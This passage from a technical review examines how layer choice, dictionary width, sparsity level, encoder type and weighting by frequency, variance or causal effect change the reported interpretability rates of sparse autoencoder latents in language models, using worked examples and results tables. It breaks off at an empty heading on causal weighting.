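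Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, but also that later latents might be more complex or easier to explain by their effects on the output. For example, one final-layer latent fires inside parentheses and predicts the closing one. Their scoring model was given only activating texts, so it would have missed such effects. The weight-based results make the explanation based on output effects more plausible, since they show that late latents strongly affect particular output tokens.

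Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a different pattern in their JumpReLU study. They scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, trained on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Layer 20, in the middle of the 42-layer model, seemed to score worst. Abstract features are supposed to be in the middle layers, so this result counts against treating a high score as a sign of interesting features. But as noted earlier, abstract features may just be harder to label.

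*From Input to Output* has the most useful figures for specific layers. It tested 50 latents from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The input score combines how often a latent activates on texts that fit its label and how often it stays off on near misses. The output score measures how well a second label matches the tokens that the latent promotes. To pass overall, a latent needed good scores on both and a clear connection between the two labels. An AI agent could revise the labels for up to ten rounds.

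| Layer | First input score | First output score | Passed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 84% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 74% |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 74% |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 78% |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 90% |

With the first labels, layer 0 was easiest to explain by what activates it and layer 24 by what it promotes, as expected. Revising the labels raised every input score above 0.9 and every output score to between 0.66 and 0.72, which removed most of the difference between layers. Some of the original difference therefore came from poor labels.

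The pass rates are lowest in layers 6 and 12, but the evidence for a real dip is weak. The largest gap among the ten possible pairs of layers is 16 points, between layers 12 and 24, and with 50 latents per layer its margin of error is about 15 points. The rates also probably overstate how many latents are interpretable, because the agent revised its labels using the same scores that determined whether they passed. Before revision, only 4% to 14% of latents in each layer passed all the tests.

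### Other differences between layers

Scores can also differ between layers for reasons other than what the model represents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that their results for each layer combine dictionaries with very different L0. The share of dead latents varied too, and at layer 20 the original Gated training method left about 40% of latents dead.

Using the same L0 (number of active latents) at every layer would not fully solve the problem, because the dictionaries for layers that are harder to reconstruct would leave out more information. Matching explained variance instead would require more active latents in those layers. It would be better to score several dictionaries with different L0 values at each layer and compare the resulting curves.

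Comparisons between sites have a similar problem, because similar explained variance can accompany very different amounts of damage to the model's predictions. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that explained variance was roughly comparable for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed predictions most in the residual stream. They suggest this is because all information from earlier layers reaches later ones through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention output adds only a little to it.

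In the JumpReLU study, attention outputs seemed to get the lowest automated scores of the three sites. Human raters had passed 80% of attention-output latents in GPT-2 Small, but the two results don't contradict each other because the models and tests differ. The low automated scores may partly reflect a weakness of the scoring model. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on neighboring tokens, and attention-output latents may often have such patterns because attention outputs carry information from other tokens.

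### Why Claude's features came from the middle layer

Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. They gave three reasons:

- The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training and running an SAE on it costs less.
- It should reduce the problem of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over the outputs of several layers, because the residual stream adds those outputs together.
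- They expected the middle layer to contain "interesting, abstract features".

These are sensible reasons for a first attempt on a large model. But the third, that the team expected to find abstract features in the middle layer, means that selection began before anyone searched for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The report then lists as a key result that its features are "highly abstract". This doesn't weaken the claim that abstract latents exist in Claude, but it means that even a perfect random sample from these dictionaries would describe only the middle layer.

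Suppose 20% of latents are abstract in the middle third of a model's layers and 5% are abstract elsewhere. If every layer has a dictionary of the same width, the rate for the whole model is 10%, half of what a middle-layer sample would suggest. Nobody has measured the real rates for Claude. Adding up dictionaries also counts some features more than once, because similar latents recur in neighboring layers. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that many of the more than 30 million latents in Gemma Scope probably overlap.

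Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which makes comparisons across a whole model much easier. But its dictionaries with about a million latents, the size of Claude's smallest dictionary, cover only three layers of each model. According to *ScopeSAE* (2026), the compute needed to train a separate SAE for each layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and the dictionaries are hard to compare because they don't share a set of directions. Separate dictionaries also don't show how latents in different layers combine to produce an output.

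## Effects of dictionary width, sparsity level and encoder type

Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model can differ a lot because their trainers choose the width, L0 and encoder. Autointerp scores usually rise with width, often rise as L0 falls, and hardly differ among the newer encoders. But a wider or sparser dictionary can score better even though its latents are less reliable detectors of the concepts they seem to represent.

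### Width

#### Feature splitting

As a dictionary gets wider, one broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent in Claude split into two and then eleven as the dictionary widened.

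Features can also split by letter case. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and either one combined latent or two separate ones may be useful.

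To measure splitting, they train a classifier for a letter on the single best latent and then add a second latent. If the classifier's F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, rises by more than 0.03, they count the letter as split. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test but counts a latent as representing a letter only if the latent's F1 score is above 0.4.

Splitting can raise the share of latents that are interpretable without adding new concepts. Suppose 600 of a dictionary's 1,000 latents are interpretable. In a dictionary of 4,000, each of those 600 might split into five, giving 3,000 interpretable latents and 1,000 others. The interpretable share would rise from 60% to 75%, but those latents would only divide the same 600 concepts more finely.

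#### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words to study absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one. They found a latent that fired on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired there instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much in the "starts with S" direction.

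The model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction to name the word's first letter. Removing the latent harmed this ability far more than removing any other latent did, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first deleted that component from the latent's direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and are both present at strength 1. With separate latents, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions can reproduce the same vector with a penalty of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. It also uses one place in a TopK budget instead of two. The reconstruction is just as accurate, because "short" always starts with "s". *C²R* gives a general proof that both kinds of sparsity constraint favor this arrangement.

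Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. But when one feature could fire only if a second, more general feature did, the SAE's latent for the general feature stayed off whenever the specific feature fired.

Absorption lowers sensitivity, so the usual interpretability tests easily miss it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes over.

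*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more flexible score that also counts partial absorption. The score is the average share of a dictionary's first-letter information that comes from absorbing latents instead of the main ones. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened for all seven types of SAE tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. This fits the earlier finding that sensitivity falls with width.

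The amount of absorption depends heavily on the model. In *C²R*, dictionaries with a BatchTopK encoder, 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 had an absorption score of 0.19 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.11 at layer 20. At layer 20 of two larger models, the scores were 0.15 for Llama 3 8B and 0.007 for Qwen3-8B. These scores measure absorption only for first-letter features, so they don't show how often latents for abstract concepts have similar gaps.

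#### Dead latents

The share of dead latents can grow with width, which lowers the rate for the whole dictionary. The table combines the dead shares of the three Claude dictionaries with a hypothetical rate of 80% among alive latents.

| Width | Dead | Alive latents | Interpretable share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 78% |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 52% |
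| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 28% |

The widest Claude dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones. Better training can prevent many latents from dying. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, but only 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary. *C²R* reports dead shares below 1% for four training methods and 4.6% for a fifth, all in dictionaries with 65,536 latents. The dead share therefore depends partly on the training method, and the relationship between width and dead latents in the Claude dictionaries may not hold elsewhere.

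#### More interpretable latents or a larger share

Wider dictionaries almost certainly contain more interpretable latents, but it is harder to establish whether a larger share of their latents is interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues scored 1,000 alive latents per dictionary and found that average scores generally rose as width increased from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, whatever the encoder. Scores also rose in the Gemma Scope dictionaries as width increased from about 16,000 to a million latents.

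However, their test is lenient toward narrow latents. The judge sees 14 texts per latent, of which ten are random, two are among the strongest activations and two are sampled in a way that favors strong activations. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a judge that rejects all 14 is right on ten of them, or 71%. A label that is too broad can also do well, as with the label "stop" earlier.

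Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. If a mathematics latent split into latents for algebra, geometry and calculus, all three could therefore score well with the same overly broad label.

Gao and colleagues also tried explaining GPT-2 Small's latents with short token patterns, some of which had wildcards. These explanations generally worked best for dictionaries with more latents and a lower L0. This is further evidence that latents in wider dictionaries are easier to explain, but latents that fit short token patterns are likely to be surface features, so the result gives no reason to expect a larger share of abstract features.

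Training time could bias the comparison in the other direction. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of every width on the same 500 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as its width to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about five times as many tokens, so the widest dictionaries may have been less fully trained than the narrow ones.

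The share of alive latents that pass an automated test probably rises with dictionary width. This doesn't show that the typical latent in a wider dictionary is more like the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because part of the rise may come from feature splitting and lenient tests. A large share of dead latents could also cancel out the rise across the whole dictionary. Wider dictionaries also gain latents for rarer concepts, which matters more for coverage than for the pass rate.

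### Sparsity level

#### How a low L0 mixes concepts

If more concepts are present than a dictionary can represent with separate latents, training may favor latents that combine them. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strengths, and the dictionary can activate only one latent per token. The first concept appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. A latent that points along the first concept misses the second whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4.

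Now let the latent's direction be a mixture, with weight α on the first concept and 1 − α on the second. The average error becomes:

$$E(\alpha) = 0.4\,\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 + (1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

At α = 0.6, the error is only 0.15. The mixed latent gives a better reconstruction but no longer represents either concept cleanly. The example comes from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which proves in a simplified setting that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Training that started at the correct dictionary would move away from it.

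They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent, but the SAE still had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features (4.88), so choosing between the two by reconstruction would favor the wrong one.

If L0 is too low, a latent can also pick up a negative amount of an unrelated concept that rarely occurs with its main one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a "French poetry" latent that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

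Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but many latents remain correct. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started too low and was raised.

#### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing indirectly, by how similar the latents' directions are. Directions should be more alike if many latents contain some of the same concept. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also performed best near that L0 across a set of more than 100 tasks.

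For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250. Most of the public dictionaries they surveyed, which cover various models, have an L0 below 100. This is good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful, but the exact target is uncertain because some of their similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad values. They also studied only a few layers and assumed that concepts correspond to linear directions.

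Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerp scores are often higher for dictionaries with a lower L0, probably because the scores depend much more on specificity than on sensitivity. A latent that fires only on the clearest cases is easy to label. In the study of first letters, latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high specificity but low sensitivity, and the reverse was true for dictionaries with a high L0.

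Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report autointerp scores, so their results don't show how many latents in a sparse dictionary would fail an interpretability test. The mixing of concepts in a latent may also be easier to see in its effects than in the texts that activate it. They suspect that mixing helps explain disappointing steering results, because artificially activating a mixed latent pushes the model toward several concepts at once.

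The best L0 depends on what the researcher measures:

| Measure | Best L0 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for first letters, Gemma 2 2B layers 0–12 | 25 to 50 | Chanin and colleagues |
| Latents for first letters, Gemma 2 2B layers 13–25 | 50 to 100 | Chanin and colleagues |
| Compromise across the *SAEBench* measures | 50 to 150 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Classification with a few latents, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | About 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
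| Changing one fact or category without affecting others | Above 400 | Karvonen and colleagues |

A single L0 may not suit every latent in a dictionary. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some BatchTopK latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. They think JumpReLU works better at a high L0 because it learns a separate threshold for each latent. The best L0 should also be lower for a narrower dictionary. In their artificial data, which had 50 features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents.

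### Encoder type

*SAEBench* compares more than 200 dictionaries from seven training methods, including ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and p-annealing. P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder but gradually changes the L1 penalty into one that comes closer to counting active latents.

The seventh, Matryoshka, nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and trains each to reconstruct the activations by itself. This should make absorption less likely, because a general latent in the smallest dictionary still has to fire on "short" when the specific latent for that word exists only in a larger dictionary.

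Among dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka did best on five of eight measures (including absorption), especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. Its reconstructions were worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK. ReLU did worst on five measures. Karvonen and colleagues did not single out Matryoshka or ReLU on autointerp, which they note often fails to distinguish encoders.

Other comparisons don't agree on a ranking. *CE-Bench* (2025) tested 36 dictionaries of the same width for Gemma 2 2B, none of them Matryoshka, and found that TopK and p-annealing consistently had the highest predicted interpretability. In one comparison in *C²R*, at layer 12 of the same model, TopK scored 0.88 on autointerp and BatchTopK scored 0.92. At layer 20, both scored about 0.93. These comparisons used only 128 latents per dictionary and a single training run, so the gap at layer 12 is weak evidence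 against TopK.

#### Consistency regularization

*C²R* tests whether a dictionary can have less splitting and absorption without losing interpretability. It adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. Suppose a concept appears 16 times at strength 1. If one latent fires every time, the square root of its summed squared activations is √16 = 4. If two latents each fire on half the occurrences, their square roots add up to 2√8, or about 5.7. An ordinary L1 penalty would be 16 in both cases, so it doesn't favor a single consistent latent.

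The new penalty depends on how similar two latents' directions are, since unrelated concepts should keep separate latents. The researchers added it to BatchTopK and compared the result with ordinary BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, which directly discourages similar directions. All dictionaries had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95% confidence intervals.

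| Training method | Autointerp score | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 ± 0.012 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 ± 0.008 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| BatchTopK with *C²R* | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

The new penalty cut absorption by about two-thirds but had no significant effect on the autointerp score. This is strong evidence that the two metrics measure different things. A reader could not tell from an autointerp score of 0.93 whether the general latents had many gaps or few.

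All four interpretability scores are close to the maximum, and the intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of about 0.01. The test can detect large differences, however. AbsTopK, an encoder that allows negative activations, scored only 0.68, and adding the new penalty raised its score to 0.76.

Autointerp can also miss differences that other tests detect. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries for a trained Pythia-1B model and a randomly initialized version. The trained model's dictionaries had only slightly higher autointerp scores, but their latents were much better at classifying known concepts.

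Gao and colleagues found a clearer benefit of TopK over ReLU. For each latent, they built an explanation out of token patterns from up to 16 random activations and tested it on 16 more. At the same width and a similar L0, the explanations for TopK latents covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of the new activations, with only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK produces fewer spurious activations. The *SAEBench* autointerp test would probably miss much of this advantage, because its activating texts favor strong activations.

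The newer encoders therefore seem to differ more in how completely and cleanly their latents fire than in how many of those latents a judge can explain. The human ratings fit this, as they were similar for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. Changing what the SAE reconstructs may affect the kind of features it learns more than changing the encoder does, since training on averaged passages doubled the share of abstract latents.

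### Making rates comparable

If two encoders have different L0 values, the sparser one may get a better autointerp score just because it is sparser. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several dictionaries for each method, with L0 values from 20 to 200, and comparing the whole curves. The ranking of methods can also change with L0. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often loses its advantage, and ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 latents do best at classifying concepts with a single latent.

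As with comparisons between layers, matching L0 doesn't make a comparison fair if one dictionary reconstructs much less of the original activations. *C²R* tested a version of its penalty that ignores whether latents have similar directions. At the same L0 of 100, this version's latents were the easiest to explain, with an autointerp score of 0.987, but a measure of how well its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

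Matching dictionaries by reconstruction error is also a problem when their widths differ. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary can more easily achieve a low error because it has more latents to choose from. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector, which would give perfect reconstruction with one active latent per token but explain nothing. Comparisons of width should therefore hold L0 fixed and report reconstruction separately, while comparisons of encoders should hold width fixed and cover a range of L0 values.

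Published interpretability rates are directly comparable only if the studies also share these settings:

- the language model, layer and site
- the training text, the number of tokens and the training procedure
- the rule for excluding dead or rare latents
- the models that write and judge the labels
- the mix of strong, weak and non-activating texts in the test
- the score or rating that counts as a pass

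Comparisons within *SAEBench* or within *C²R* come close to meeting these conditions, but comparisons between the two do not, even when both use 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *SAEBench* trained its dictionaries on the Pile, a text dataset, and used GPT-4o mini to judge 1,000 latents from each. The main *C²R* experiments used web text, GPT-5-mini and 128 latents per dictionary. Any of these choices could explain a difference of a few points between their scores.

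## Weighting features by firing frequency, variance explained or causal effect

Nearly every rate so far counts each latent once, so a latent that fires on one token in a million counts as much as one that fires on every other token. That suits a reader who wants to know what a randomly drawn latent will look like. But someone who looks up the active latents on ordinary text will see the frequent latent half a million times as often as the rare one.

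### One dictionary, five rates

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* passes a stated test of interpretability and 0 if it fails, and give each latent a weight *w*ᵢ. The weighted rate is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, *R* is the fraction of latents that are interpretable. If each latent is weighted by its firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it fires, *R* is the fraction of all firings that come from interpretable latents. These weights sum to L0, the average number of latents active per token.

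Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents. Of these, 990 fire on 0.1% of tokens each, and 80% of them are interpretable. The other ten fire on 30% of tokens each, and only two of them are interpretable. The plain rate is 794 out of 1,000, or 79.4%. But the 990 rare latents supply only 0.99 active latents per token, while the ten frequent ones supply 3. The frequency-weighted rate is:

$$R = \frac{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 3}{0.99 + 3} \approx 35\%$$

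Weighting by firing frequency gives dead latents a weight of zero, so nobody has to decide whether to count them. It also stops feature splitting from inflating the rate, because the new latents divide the original latent's firings between them and the total weight stays the same.

Firing frequency ignores how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang use a weight that includes strength, which they call dominance. On each token, a latent's dominance is its share of the total activation:

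$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

Averaging this over many tokens gives the latent's weight. The shares are only comparable if all the directions have the same length.

Variance explained weights strong activations more heavily because it depends on their squares. A latent with a direction of length one that fires on a share *p* of tokens, always at strength *a*, has a variance of *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). If it fires at the same strength on every token, its variance is zero, since the decoder's bias could add the same constant vector.

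These contributions don't add up to the total when directions overlap. Suppose two latents fire at strength 1 on the same token and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their sum has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. Removing either one causes a squared error of 1, so their separate contributions add up to only 2. If the similarity is −0.6, the squared length is 0.8, but the separate contributions still add up to 2. A researcher therefore needs a rule for dividing the overlap, and the rule affects the weights.

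Causal weights measure what a latent does to the model's output. The direct method is ablation: remove the latent's contribution, run the rest of the model and record how much the predictions change. This takes a separate run for each latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a cheaper estimate in their JumpReLU study, multiplying a latent's activation by how quickly the correct next token's score *s* rises along its direction:

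$$g_i = z_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x s$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every active latent. Ablation effects aren't additive either, because a second latent may carry the same information and compensate for the loss of the first.

To compare these weights on the invented dictionary, suppose also that rare latents fire at strength 5 and frequent ones at strength 1, and that all latents fire independently in perpendicular directions. Suppose too that removing a rare latent where it fires changes the predictions ten times as much as removing a frequent one. For simplicity, the activation row uses average activation instead of each token's share.

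| Weight | One rare latent | One frequent latent | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| Firing frequency | 0.001 | 0.3 | 35% |
| Average activation | 0.005 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Variance | 0.025 | 0.21 | 75% |
| Average ablation effect | 0.01 | 0.3 | 66% |

The same latents pass the test in every row. If all the latents fired at strength 1, the activation rate would fall to 35% and the variance rate to 39%.

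### Sampling for a weighted rate

A plain random sample is a poor basis for estimating a weighted rate. A sample of 100 latents from the invented dictionary has about a 35% chance of including none of the ten frequent latents, and the estimate would then be near 80%. If it includes exactly one, the estimate will be about 95% if that latent passes and about 20% if it fails.

Real dictionaries can be nearly as uneven. In the median dictionary that Zhang and Wang examined, 3.3% of the latents accounted for half of the total activation, and 26.6% accounted for 90%. A random sample of 100 latents would include about three from that top 3.3%.

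One solution is to draw random tokens and rate every latent active on them, because the pass rate among these firings directly estimates the frequency-weighted rate. Bricken and colleagues' page listing all the latents active on 25 texts would be a reasonable place to start. Another solution is to sample frequent and rare latents separately and combine the two pass rates according to each group's total weight.

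Selecting latents by a firing threshold also weights them, giving 1 to those inside the chosen range and 0 to the rest. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* drew its latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and 17 of 141 (12%) met its stricter standard. That rate doesn't describe the whole dictionary or the latents a user would see most often.

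### Dominant latents are slightly harder to explain

Zhang and Wang studied more than 600 dictionaries, mostly for models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters, to test whether dominant latents are as interpretable as others. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequent latents carried 7.8% of the activation on a token. This share ranged from 3.8% to 12.4% in the middle half of dictionaries and exceeded 30% in a few.

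In the median dictionary, these ten latents could lower an activation-weighted rate only a little. If all ten failed and the others had a weighted rate of 80%, the overall rate would be about 74%. In a dictionary where ten latents carried 30% of the activation, the overall rate would be 56%.

Zhang and Wang tested interpretability with a procedure they call DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation):

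1. Rank the latents by average dominance, divide them into four equal groups and draw 20 from each.
2. Have Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write a short label from each latent's 20 strongest texts.
3. Give the same model the label and three new texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ask it to put them in order.
4. Score the latent by how often the order is exactly right over 20 questions.

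Guessing would be right one time in six, or 17%. Latents in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was in this direction in 65% of dictionaries, and it is far too consistent to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸). It also varied with the encoder:

| Encoder | Median L0 | Score of the most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
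| BatchTopK | 49 | 61.5% | −5.9 points |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 61.6% | −4.0 points |
| TopK | 100 | 59.2% | −5.1 points |
| P-annealing | 292 | 67.1% | −3.2 points |
| ReLU | 354 | 60.5% | −1.1 points |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 58.7% | +1.1 points |
| Gated | 1,383 | 60.8% | +1.7 points |

The gap tends to disappear as L0 rises, and the last two differences are not significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries had too many active latents for any of them to dominate. Their results on artificial data with known concepts support this for JumpReLU. With sparsity controlled, the most dominant quarter matched single concepts significantly less well than the rest in all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries, but in only 3 of 15 Gated dictionaries. Overall, this happened in 71 of 105 dictionaries. The gap also depends on the language model. In dictionaries that Zhang and Wang trained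 on GPT-2 Small, the most dominant quarter scored 2.7 points higher than the rest.

A gap of 2.3 points is small. The unweighted average over all four quarters is about 63.5%, and putting all the weight on the most dominant quarter would lower it by less than two points. In the invented example, the fall from 79% to 35% required a gap of 60 points. A weighted score could still fall further if the few most dominant latents are much worse than the rest of their quarter, and a random sample of 20 may miss them.

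The "least dominant" quarter also excluded most rare latents, because Zhang and Wang kept only latents that fired in at least 80 sequences. With their typical settings of 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, a latent had to fire on at least one token in 320, or about 0.3%. Most latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* were active in less than 0.1% of the data and would probably have failed this requirement. The study therefore compares dominant latents with moderately frequent ones.

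The test may also be harder for frequent latents. The high and medium texts seem to come from neighboring groups of 20 near the top of a latent's range. The activations in those two groups may be almost equal for a latent that fires in 1,500 sequences, but they will usually be further apart for one that fires in 80. This can't explain the whole gap, because the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing frequencies. It also persisted on average with longer labels and, in a check on six dictionaries, with a different explainer and judge.

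#### Near-duplicates

Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Depending on the encoder, only 0.2% to 3.8% of latents in the most dominant quarter had a redundant partner. Among the ten most dominant latents, however, 21% to 40% had one within that quarter.

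In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only 7 times, and separately 316 and 57 times, but their directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the token "aim" by a similar amount. A judge who saw only activating texts would give these latents different labels and pass both, without noticing that they affect the output in almost the same way.

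### Dense latents

The quarter that Zhang and Wang call dominant can include latents that fire on well under 1% of tokens. Dense latents, which fire on more than 10%, are a much smaller group. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 79, were dense, even at the highest L0 they tested. However, 79 dense latents would account for at least 7.9 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token.

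TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries usually had more dense latents, defined as those firing more than 10% of the time, than Gated ones. When the threshold was lowered to 1%, Gated dictionaries had about as many as JumpReLU, and considerably more when L0 was high. A Gated dictionary may therefore spread its frequent firings over more latents that each fire less than 10% of the time.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report that dense JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable, though less so in sparser dictionaries. Their main audits were very unlikely to detect this. If 0.06% of latents are dense, their 405 human ratings would include about 0.24 dense latents on average, and an automated sample of 1,000 would include about 0.6. Their finding that the encoders had similar ratings therefore applies almost entirely to non-dense latents.

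#### Are dense latents training errors?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that dense latents reflect real signals in the model and are not accidents of SAE training. If so, training better dictionaries might not fix low weighted rates. In the main experiment, on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, the researchers deleted every direction spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, but deleting the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

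This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents to form. It doesn't show that each dense latent has a clear meaning, because an SAE could divide a real signal arbitrarily among its latents.

Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, including most of those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. Because a latent's activation can't be negative, the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. A signal such as position in a sentence is relevant to every token, so the pair fires very often. A plain count includes this one quantity as two latents, and frequency weighting gives it a large share of the total.

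The researchers sorted dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of cases where it changes |
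| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder's weight in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | Possible next tokens with the same first letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share the letter |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
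| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

At layer 25, nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. The mix varied by layer. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, context-binding latents appeared in middle layers, and dense alphabet latents appeared only at the end. The paper reports explaining fewer than half of the dense latents across the model.

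Even knowing a latent's class tells us less about it than an ordinary label would. Most principal-component latents are not interpretable at first sight. Nullspace latents are hard to explain from the texts that activate them, and removing some of them had almost no effect on how certain the model's prediction was. Removing one pair had a strong effect, so the researchers have a plausible account of that pair's function. But the class as a whole only passes a geometric test, which a rater could reasonably refuse to count as an interpretation.

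The context-binding latents would probably fail a standard interpretability audit even if they have a consistent function, because the audit mixes passages from many texts. One pair of layer-12 latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with 11 such pairs, chosen for how reliably steering changed the topic, and had a language model judge which latent each continuation resembled. The judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared continuations with activating passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts.

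The paper therefore changes which latents count as interpretable, which matters much more when the weights favor dense latents. If five of the ten frequent latents in the invented dictionary passed instead of two, the plain rate would rise only 0.3 points, to 79.7%, while the frequency-weighted rate would rise from 35% to 57%. However, most of this evidence so far comes from one collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for a small model, and the researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

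### Weighting by causal effect

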